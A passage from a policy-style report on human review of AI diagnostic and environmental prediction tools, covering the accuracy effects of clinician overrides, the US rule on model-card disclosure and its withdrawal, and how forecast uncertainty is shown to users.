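Skilled reviewers also need time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when many other things demanded their attention. The ward imagined earlier, with 60 alerts a day, would need five hours a day to give each alert five minutes. If staff have one hour, they can review 12 alerts properly or all 60 for a minute each. The exemption for non-urgent software therefore depends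 on staffing that a developer cannot guarantee.

### Information that the platform lacks

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft published a test of the system in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for 304 complex cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and for a second group of less unusual emergency department cases.

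| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

MAI-DxO scored 80% on the emergency cases, compared with 47% for primary care physicians and general internists working alone. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle such complex cases, and they did not take part. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and the rest from Microsoft's panel, so other systems built on those models may do nearly as well.

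The gaps are large enough to cast doubt on whether a lone generalist can supervise such a system on difficult cases. But a simulation removes one of the reviewer's main advantages. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a patient is confused, or learn from a relative that the patient stopped taking a drug. In a simulated case, neither the doctor nor the software can learn anything the case writer left out.

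Simulated cases also leave out the work of collecting data. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound to scan the same five patients. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. The operators' biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the software's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. Five patients are too few for a general estimate, but the experiment shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on the person who supplies its input.

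The journal's cases also differ from those in most hospitals. Journals publish complex cases because they are unusual and someone eventually solved them. Most hospital patients have common conditions, and some leave without a diagnosis. A system that readily suggests rare diseases could do well on the journal's cases but order many needless tests on a general ward, because few patients there have those diseases. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, but the study did not measure whether any patient would have been better off.

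A separate study in *Science*, published on 30 April 2026, used real emergency department records, which makes it a stronger test. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). However, Smithsonian Magazine reports that the comparison used only written documentation. The model therefore benefited from the observations of a triage nurse, who had seen the patients and decided what to write down, while the physicians could not add observations of their own. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that should test this better, because patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

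In a 2026 report quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026), UNEP's main argument for human review is that AI models do not understand the context of a particular site, so people must check their output before anyone acts on it. In UNEP's methane alert system, at least two analysts independently review every plume that the models flag.

A second analyst helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 20% of false plumes and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4% of them. If both are misled by the same bright rock, or both trust the model's flag, they could both accept as many as 20%. The second review would be more independent if the analysts examined the image before seeing the flag.

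UNEP's analysts also find the 15–20% of confirmed plumes that the models miss, and UNEP uses those to improve the models. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can remove false alarms but cannot catch cases the model missed. The cost-based risk score had the same problem, since it did not prompt anyone to look at low-scoring patients.

### When an override lowers accuracy

A reviewer can correct a platform's errors but can also spoil its correct answers. Let a be the share of cases the platform gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The final accuracy is

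a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

Review therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)c > ad.

Suppose a reviewer changes 10% of a platform's right answers to wrong ones. If the platform is right 60% of the time, the reviewer has to correct more than 15% of its wrong answers to improve its accuracy. If it is right 83% of the time, MAI-DxO's score on the complex cases, the reviewer has to correct about 49%. At 95%, even a reviewer who corrected every wrong answer would lower the accuracy, because out of every 100 answers they would correct 5 and make 9.5 wrong.

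Chanda and colleagues published counts that allow this to be applied to real doctors. Those counts imply the following results for the 736 answers in the CORA study.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA alone answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, while the doctors who reviewed its advice answered 82.6% correctly. The doctors avoided 31 of its errors but gave wrong answers to 67 questions that it had answered correctly. In most of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and kept it. CORA helped the doctors a great deal, but they would have done better on these questions by copying its answers. If doctors avoided a tool's errors and missed its correct answers at these same rates, their review would improve accuracy only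 if the tool was right less than about 76% of the time.

Trials of general-purpose language models have had similar results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians solved written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

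These comparisons favour the software in two ways. The doctors had no patient in front of them, so they could add little information of their own. The scores also count errors without weighing the harm they cause. A doctor who stops one fatal dose and needlessly changes five harmless prescriptions lowers the accuracy score but may save a life. An override policy should therefore depend on the decision. A hospital could require a second opinion before staff reject a reliable diagnosis but let anyone stop a drug that looks dangerous.

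Automation bias does less damage when the tool is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction that could have harmed the patient. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. If the model had been wrong 30% of the time, as in the mammography experiment, the same 10% rate would have produced potentially harmful errors in 3% of all observations. The low overall rate is therefore mainly due to the model's accuracy, which needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

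Reviewers also have difficulty finding an error that is spread across many patients. Obermeyer's team found that doctors who decided on extra care corrected only a small part of the racial bias in the cost-based score. Changing what the model predicted would have corrected far more. The doctors were limited because they saw patients individually, and the bias was visible only when thousands were compared.

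### Weather forecasters as reviewers

Weather forecasters come closer than most reviewers to meeting the four premises. They compare several models, have training in the physics, and learn within days whether their changes helped. At the Met Office, Britain's weather service, a team of senior meteorologists called the Expert Weather Hub advises on changes to model output. According to Tech Monitor, the agency's chief AI officer, Kirstine Dale, argues that people are still needed to interpret unprecedented events and validate results.

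The Met Office has an interest in defending its forecasters' role, but David Novak and colleagues measured what forecasters add in a 2014 study in *Weather and Forecasting*, using years of forecasts from the US Weather Prediction Center. For heavy rain one day ahead, the human forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40% and on the European model by 5% to 15%. They also improved on automated temperature forecasts several days ahead. Large changes to those forecasts, of at least 8°F (4.4°C), generally helped most, which suggests that the forecasters could recognise when the automated forecast was badly wrong.

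However, the forecasters did not beat the best statistically corrected ensemble, so whether they added value depended on what they were compared with. The study also predates today's AI models. The National Hurricane Center's recent record is similarly mixed. Its forecasters beat the models on rapid intensification but trailed DeepMind's model on storm tracks at most lead times in 2025.

Forecasters can learn from such results because weather services save the model's output, the official forecast and the eventual weather. A hospital often saves only the final decision, so it cannot tell whether its doctors improve on the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting both harmful and helpful changes. If the hospital later added confirmed diagnoses, it could calculate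 c and d for its own staff. It would also need to check some cases that the software did not flag, because override records omit patients whom both the software and the doctor missed.

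## What developers must tell users

Reviewers can judge a platform's output better if they know what its developer built it to predict, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in tests. Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required developers of certified health record software to give users these facts about their predictive tools. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Developers of environmental platforms mostly disclose such facts by custom, but several publish their past predictions, so outsiders can check how accurate those predictions were.

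### Disclosure, explanation and proof

Disclosure is general information that the developer gives users about a platform, such as its purpose, training data and known limits, and it is the same for every patient or river. An explanation covers a single output, for example by highlighting an area on an X-ray. Proof of performance is a test result that someone other than the developer can check.

| | Example for a sepsis model | What the user learns |
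|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer trained it on adults at three city hospitals | Whether it suits this hospital's patients |
| Explanation | A fast pulse and low blood pressure raised this patient's score | What lay behind one alert |
| Proof of performance | At this hospital, 13% of alerts were correct | How far to trust its alerts |

Disclosing a figure does not prove that it is accurate. Michigan's researchers measured a much lower AUC for the first Epic sepsis model than Epic's fact sheet gave. A hospital can measure a model's accuracy even if the developer discloses nothing, but it will struggle to explain a poor result.

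Many developers publish a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended use and its accuracy for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019.

### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for developers of electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, so nearly all of them use it. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

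In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, part of which concerned predictive decision support. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines this as technology based on models that derive relationships from training or example data. A sepsis alert is one example. From January 2025, the rule required developers to let users see 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied with certified software.

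| Kind of attribute | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what its output represents |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks, unsuitable settings |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the data included, whether race or age was an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to reduce bias |
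| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place and who ran it |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy in the developer's own data and elsewhere |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks accuracy, results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates or corrects the model |

Hospitals could use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools.

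The rule did not cover a tool that a hospital bought from another company and connected itself. ONC had considered requiring record software to indicate when other companies' attributes were missing, but dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. Developers could also mark some attributes as unavailable, including all four on external validation. They had to show the attributes only to the software's users, so journalists and outside researchers had no right to see them.

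### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the attributes, and it did so in its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December. The rule also ends developers' duties to manage risks and keep the attributes up to date, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

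ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC therefore dropped many of its proposed changes after hearing objections, but it kept this one.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), gave four main reasons:

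- Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.
- The expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024, ONC had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models.
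- The rule covered certified record software but not other companies selling similar tools.
- The work was a burden on developers and held back innovation.

ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to review actions taken under an earlier order on AI safety. But ONC had first proposed the attributes more than six months before that earlier order.

There is little evidence on use. ONC's source for the claim about clinicians was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the developers who had to do the work. Hospitals had begun to receive the attributes less than four months before the letter. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC justified removing a different requirement with counts of use, such as 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled between records. Developers could presumably also count how often users open a model card,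 but ONC gave no such figure. The lack of public evidence may mean that nobody opened the cards or only that nobody published a count.

The complaint about uneven treatment is stronger, because a hospital may run two similar sepsis models, one from its health record supplier and one from another company, and only the first had to come with the attributes. Extending the requirement to both would also have fixed this, but ONC said it lacked the legal authority.

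The headline saving of $1.55 billion covers all of HTI-5, not just the model cards. It is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever. Over ten years, the savings total about $1.1 billion before discounting, which is less than ONC's earlier upper estimate of the benefit from better sepsis models. Both the savings and the sepsis benefit are forecasts, and less than a year of use was too short to test a ten-year benefit.

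ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that lower barriers will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in health care.

### What hospitals and California told ONC

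Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, supported many of ONC's other cuts but asked it to keep this requirement. Hospitals had told the association that the requirement was one of the few standards giving them information about AI when they bought and installed tools.

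The California Department of Justice (2026) drew on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that it began in 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned had relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models. The department argued that if users found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is weak evidence that people use such information, because they can call it important without reading it, and organisations that join such a coalition probably care more than most. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. This shows demand for the cards, but also suggests that some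 hospitals can get them without a federal rule.

The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms and did not mention model cards. In its 2025 letter, the association had said it was "simply unacceptable" to put rigorous requirements on certified software but not on other companies' products.

### Whether disclosure protects patients

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that it protects patients by helping hospitals avoid or correct poor tools. For this to work, the disclosed information must be accurate and relevant, and someone able to act on it must read it.

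The 31 attributes are relevant to earlier failures, such as the health-risk score that Obermeyer's team studied. A card for that score would have had to state that its output was predicted cost, and a careful buyer could then have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need. But the accuracy figures on the card would have looked good for both Black and White patients, because the score predicted cost well.

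The first Epic sepsis model is a harder case. HTI-1 required developers to declare certain inputs, mainly patient characteristics such as race, sex and age, along with social circumstances and health assessments. Epic could have met that requirement without disclosing that the model used antibiotic orders, a sign that a clinician already suspects infection. The rule also did not explicitly require developers to state how they had defined sepsis, so Epic might not have had to mention that it used billing codes to do so.

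Developers can also disclose false information. California pointed to a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health AI company over false claims to health care providers. A signed card may at least make it easier to prove that a developer made such a claim.

Hospital committees are more relevant readers of the cards than nurses on a night shift. If five committee members read a card before switching on a model that scores 20,000 patients a year, the software would log only five views, but their reading could protect all 20,000 patients. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters told ONC the real readers were the teams that buy and oversee software. This is plausible and fits what the hospital association heard, but the association's letter does not include a count of how many committees used the cards or changed a decision because of them.

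Committees also have more power than clinicians. They can refuse a tool, limit it to certain wards, change its threshold or insist on a local test first. Choosing between rival tools is harder. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, so a competitor's model whose card lists an AUC of 0.87 could be better or worse. Buyers can compare the figures only if both developers tested on the same patients and defined sepsis the same way. ONC's $3 billion estimate depended on hospitals picking the more sensitive model. ONC now hopes competition will give hospitals more choice, but they would still have trouble comparing the models.

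The cards therefore probably helped buyers somewhat but were of little use to clinicians treating patients. This evidence supports revising the cards, as California suggested, more than removing them. ONC could have dropped the display for clinicians and kept a shorter document for buyers that defined the outcome, listed all the inputs and gave results from external hospitals.

### What hospitals can still demand by contract

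Developers can still disclose anything they choose under HTI-5, and they have already written cards for many current models. A hospital that wants the same facts about the next model will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and again with every update.

A contract could also go further than HTI-1 did. A hospital could ask for:

- the exact definition of the outcome and a full list of inputs
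- notice before each update, with the old and new accuracy
- a stored copy of every score, including those that raised no alert
- the right to publish its own test results

Stored scores are especially valuable because they let the hospital measure accuracy for itself, whatever the developer discloses.

Large hospital groups may obtain such terms, but a rural hospital may have to accept the developer's standard contract. The American Hospital Association warned, in its comments on other parts of the proposal, that developers may charge extra for features that certification no longer requires. Developers could charge extra for documentation too. Independent and small rural hospitals also test their own models less often, so the hospitals that most need the developer's information may have the most trouble getting it. These hospitals could negotiate together, since a developer that has written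 a card for one customer can send it to others at almost no cost.

The loss of the attributes creates a particular problem for preventing discrimination. The federal rule ONC relies on requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. After 28 December, they will still have that duty but no general right to learn from the developer whether a tool uses those inputs.

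Records of use can include important information that a model card leaves out. Medicare is testing AI-assisted review of treatment requests in six states, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain records of the trial. Nonalgorithmic, citing press coverage of the records, reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that clinicians' review raised the share to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software may not have been wrong about all of these, since it may refer any request it cannot settle to clinicians. But anyone relying on the software would want to know this figure, and few would have guessed it from a description of the model.

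### Open forecast archives and public benchmarks

Outsiders can check many environmental platforms from their published outputs. The Fraunhofer team scored Google's river model using past forecasts that Google had released, and Gurney's group compared Climate TRACE's published emissions estimates with its own. But Gurney's group also needed documentation of Climate TRACE's method to find that a scaling factor was the main reason its traffic estimates were low.

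A forecast archive is good evidence only if it is dated and complete. If a provider makes 100 forecasts, 70 of them good, and deletes 20 of the bad ones, the success rate in the archive rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 out of 80). The provider should also store each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. A hindcast, which is produced later for a past date, is weaker evidence because the developer may have adjusted the model after seeing what happened. The licence must also let outsiders publish what they find.

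A public benchmark goes further by giving every developer the same test. WeatherBench 2, which researchers at Google and ECMWF released in 2023, provides shared weather data, error measures and scoring code, so two models' scores can be compared, unlike the accuracy figures on two hospital model cards. However, developers can tune their models to a test they know in advance, and the choice of reference data can change how models rank, as it did for forecasts of record heat.

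Property risk scores are much less open to outside testing. Readers can learn a good deal about how First Street calculates its scores, but outside researchers have struggled to test them. The company has a commercial reason to limit access, since it sells the scores. It could still release scores for a random sample of addresses, or old scores that a newer version has replaced, and keep most of the product's value.

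These environmental archives exist mostly because their owners chose to publish them, and Google could stop releasing forecasts at any time. American hospitals, by contrast, had a legal right under HTI-1 to a description of each tool, but no public record of its predictions.

### The COP31 initiative on AI and climate information

Most people who ask chatbots about climate change have no archive of past answers to check. Brazil, the United Nations and UNESCO set up the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change in 2024. It planned to launch its *Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity* on 13 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference. The initiative cited a warning from an international scientific panel on AI that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text".

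Sustainability Online's *New initiative to assess integrity of AI for climate information launched* (2026) describes a set of recommended measures for governments, AI companies, advertisers, researchers and journalists. Although the headline suggests a testing programme, the article names no chatbots to be scored and no scoring method. The initiative concerns information that people read, not the accuracy of storm forecasts or emissions estimates.

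A test of chatbots' answers about climate would need a fixed set of questions and reference answers from climate scientists. Testers would have to ask each question in several wordings, because a chatbot may answer one version correctly and another wrongly. They would also need to record the date and model version, since developers update chatbots often. Publishing the chatbots' answers would let others mark them again, but testers should keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

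### Trade secrets

Developers may object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Hospitals told California's investigators that important information often sat behind "proprietary walls". The objection is strongest for source code, training data and full lists of inputs, which a competitor could use to build a rival product. Most of the 31 attributes were descriptions and results, such as a model's intended use or its accuracy at four hospitals, and a competitor could not rebuild a model from these.

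For more sensitive material, a developer can allow confidential review, as modellers do when Florida's commission inspects their unpublished code. It can also let testers use the model without releasing it. The testers submit patient records or satellite images and compare the outputs with outcomes that the developer has not seen, much as the single-blind methane tests kept the answers from the analysts. Such a test measures accuracy but reveals little about the causes of errors. To find those, a reviewer may need to see the data and code.

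Test access carries some risk for the developer, because a rival could pose as a tester and train its own model on the outputs. Developers can forbid this by contract and limit the number of cases, but too low a limit would make the test useless. Estimating a precision of about 20% to within four percentage points takes nearly 400 alerts. If the model flags 5% of patients, the tester needs almost 8,000 patients to get that many alerts.

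Some platforms have a better reason for secrecy, because people could use the details to evade them. China's environment ministry screens vehicle-testing agencies for 20 types of suspected violation, and publishing the exact rules would help dishonest agencies avoid detection. The ministry still published the share of leads that proved accurate. Without revealing the rules, it could also inspect a random sample of agencies to estimate how many violations its models miss, and publish the estimate. Wildfire scores do not need this kind of secrecy, because an owner who clears brush near the house to lower the score also makes the house safer.

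## How uncertainty and past errors are reported to decision-makers

A model card describes a platform in general terms, but someone acting on a single forecast or score also needs to know how wrong that output could be and how wrong the platform's earlier outputs were. Providers have a separate duty to report each, because a provider can state its uncertainty carefully without disclosing a serious past error.

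### What a stated confidence covers

A forecast of a river's peak can be wrong because of chance, such as where a thunderstorm breaks, or because the modeller doesn't know something that could in principle be found out, such as the true shape of the riverbed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) calls this second kind epistemic uncertainty. It also applies to facts about the past and present, such as exactly how many people were unemployed last spring, a number that is already fixed but that nobody knows.

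Disagreement between models is evidence of ignorance, because models that give different answers about the same river cannot all be right. Suppose three models forecast peaks of 4.0, 4.6 and 5.2 metres, each with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 0.3 metres. If a forecaster trusts them equally, the variance of the combined forecast is the variance within the models plus the variance between them:

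0.3² + [(−0.6)² + 0² + 0.6²] / 3 = 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33

The combined standard deviation is the square root of 0.33, or 0.57 metres. That is nearly twice what any one of the models states.

A platform's stated confidence usually accounts for chance but only part of what is unknown. The members of a weather ensemble differ in starting conditions or random variations, but they normally share one model and its faults. NOAA's 62-member hybrid ensemble covers slightly more of the unknown because it mixes AI and physics-based members. A hospital model can give a 90% risk for a patient unlike anyone in its training data, and readers cannot tell that from the figure. A vendor's flood score for a house leaves out other vendors' conflicting scores.

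Models can also agree and all be wrong, as the AI models often were about record-breaking weather.

### Forms in which uncertainty reaches users

| Form | Example | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% chance of flooding | Users can compare it with their own action threshold | Means little without a defined place and period |
| Range | Peak of 320 to 380 cm | Gives the size of the possible error | Readers may not know how often the truth falls inside |
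| Verbal category | Flooding is "likely" | Quick to read | Readers attach different numbers to the word |
| Map or cone | Possible path of a storm | Shows who may be affected | Readers may take the edge as the limit of danger |
| Colour code | Red, yellow or green icon | Quick to scan | Hides differences within a colour |
| "Low confidence" flag | Score marked as unreliable | Prompts a check | Gives neither the size nor the direction of the likely error |
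| Refusal to answer | "Indeterminate" | Stops users relying on a guess | Leaves the hardest cases to people |

Two ways of reporting uncertainty can conflict even within one product. The National Hurricane Center (2026) gives storm surge forecasts as a range of heights but colours them by the highest value in the range. A forecast of 1 to 6 feet would therefore have the same colour as one of 4 to 6 feet.

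Words are the least reliable way to report uncertainty. In a 2004 experiment, Peter Knapp and colleagues gave 120 heart patients information about a drug's side effects. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put the chance at 34% on average, while those who read the actual rate, 2.5%, put it at 8%. European drug regulators use "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of patients. In a 2014 review of ten studies, Roland Büchter and colleagues also found that people estimated higher risks from words than from numbers.

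The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested readers in 24 countries and found that many interpreted the panel's terms as closer to 50%. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions, so a provider that wants to keep using such terms can do the same.

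### Building a range with guaranteed coverage

Coverage is how often a range contains the true value. Conformal prediction builds ranges with guaranteed coverage around the output of any model. The developer measures the model's error on each of a set of past cases not used in training, then uses those errors to set the width of the range.

Suppose a river model's last nine forecasts missed the peak by 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 41 cm. To get coverage of 1 − α from n past cases, the developer sorts the errors and takes the one in position

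k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 30 cm. If the model now forecasts a peak of 350 cm, the interval runs from 320 to 380 cm.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest old error. This holds even for a bad model, but its interval will be wide. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 old cases.

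The guarantee has limits that matter to a flood manager:

- It is an average over many possible sets of past cases. With only nine, the true coverage of this particular interval could easily be anywhere from 57% to 96%.
- It is also an average over all days. An interval that covers 88% of ordinary days and 8% of flood days has 80% coverage if one day in ten is a flood day.
- It assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If a new embankment doubles the model's errors, an interval of 30 cm either way will cover only errors that used to be 15 cm or less. That was five of the nine, so coverage drops to about half while the label still reads 80%.

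Developers can build separate intervals for flood days or give recent errors more weight. Both methods rely on fewer cases, and neither helps with the first flood after the embankment.

### Decisions about icy roads

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a road-salting game to study how people act on probabilities. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 304 American students managed a road maintenance company for 120 simulated nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Under the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 16.7%.

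Some players saw only a forecast temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, or computer advice on whether to salt. In one half of the game, the average forecast error was twice as large as in the other half. For players who had the accurate forecasts first, the table shows how much more their choices would cost per night, on average, than the best possible strategy.

| What players saw | Accurate forecasts | Inaccurate forecasts | Trust (out of 5) |
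|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and "days out of 100" | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Players who saw a probability made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. Advice alone gave no significant improvement, even though it followed the best strategy exactly. In a second experiment, explaining the advice did not help either. In a third, players who saw both advice and a probability again did better than players who saw only the temperature.

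The benefit disappeared among players who received the inaccurate forecasts first. They made worse decisions than the others even after the forecasts improved, regardless of the format they saw. A provider that launches a platform too early may therefore lose some of the value of later improvements.

Showing players the probability of freezing also led to worse decisions in one range. When the chance was 17% to 23%, just high enough to justify salting, players who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not. They may have thought the chance was too low to act on. Only a minority of these players said what chance of freezing would make them salt, but their answers averaged 27% to 31%. The same thing could happen with evacuations, where people need to act on small chances.

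The cash prize may have made players take more risks than real managers would. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, less than the average expected cost in every group. But a player who did so would have won nothing, because the prize started just above the balance that strategy would have left.

### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Officials sometimes object that admitting uncertainty makes people distrust the figures or put off acting. Van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect on trust in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw a number with a range, and some saw a number with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

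| Version | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The drop in trust from giving a range could be due to chance in this experiment. Across four pooled experiments, a range did reduce trust in the number, but by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In one experiment, on migration, people with negative and positive attitudes to immigration reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way.

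The comparison slightly favors ranges over words, since "somewhat higher or lower" contains less information than a range. But a reader given a range may not know whether it is wide. When the researchers doubled the range in the second experiment, people did not see the number as more uncertain. Adding only the word "estimated" did not convey any uncertainty.

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. An article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some readers also saw a range for the true figure, from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range considered the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The range also let them see that the reported rise was smaller than the uncertainty.

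These experiments measured trust in official statistics, not how people respond to warnings. The icy-road game is better evidence of how people act, but it supports the objection only for low probabilities. Including the threshold for action in the forecast could help, as in "20% chance of freezing; salting is worth the cost above 17%."

Waiting is sometimes the right response to uncertainty. The typical error of a hurricane forecast shrinks by more than half between three days and one day ahead, so a family that needs only six hours to leave may do better to wait for the next forecast, but a hospital that needs two days to move its patients cannot wait. A warning that states when each group must decide would help both.

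### The hurricane cone

The National Hurricane Center draws its forecast cone around circles centred on the storm's forecast positions. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors from the past five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at one day ahead, 95 at three days and 200 at five. The storm's centre will therefore be outside a given circle about one time in three.

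Many people misread the cone, and some believe that places outside it are safe, according to Jones, writing for the University of Miami. This is wrong because the storm's centre often leaves the cone, and wind, rain and surge reach far from the centre. Other readers think the widening cone means that the storm will grow. In a 2016 study, Ian Ruginski and colleagues showed students several versions of a hurricane forecast and asked how much damage an oil rig would suffer. The cone made the students more likely to think that the storm would grow.

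Other ways of showing uncertainty cause different mistakes. A map can show a sample of a hurricane's possible tracks as separate lines. Lace Padilla and colleagues found in 2017 that people expected more damage at a place if one of these lines crossed it, even though chance partly determines which lines appear.

After testing, the National Hurricane Center changed its forecast cone map to show tropical storm and hurricane watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast, and the new version became operational on or about 15 May 2026 (Rhome, 2026, *Operational Implementation of the National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Track and Error*). A resident outside the cone can now see on the same map that a warning covers their county.

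The centre also began testing a second design in 2026. It replaces the circles with ellipses, because errors in a storm's speed differ in size from errors in its direction, and is meant to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. If the designers sized each axis separately to cover 90% of errors in that direction, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the ellipse would contain the storm's centre only about 74% of the time, so the axes have to be longer to reach 90%.

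A wider cone will wrongly reassure fewer people, but it will include more people whom the storm misses. It will still show only where the middle of the storm may go. The forecasting centre's surge map is closer to what a household needs. For each location, it shows the water level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded, which the centre describes as a reasonable worst case.

### Showing clinicians an AI's uncertainty

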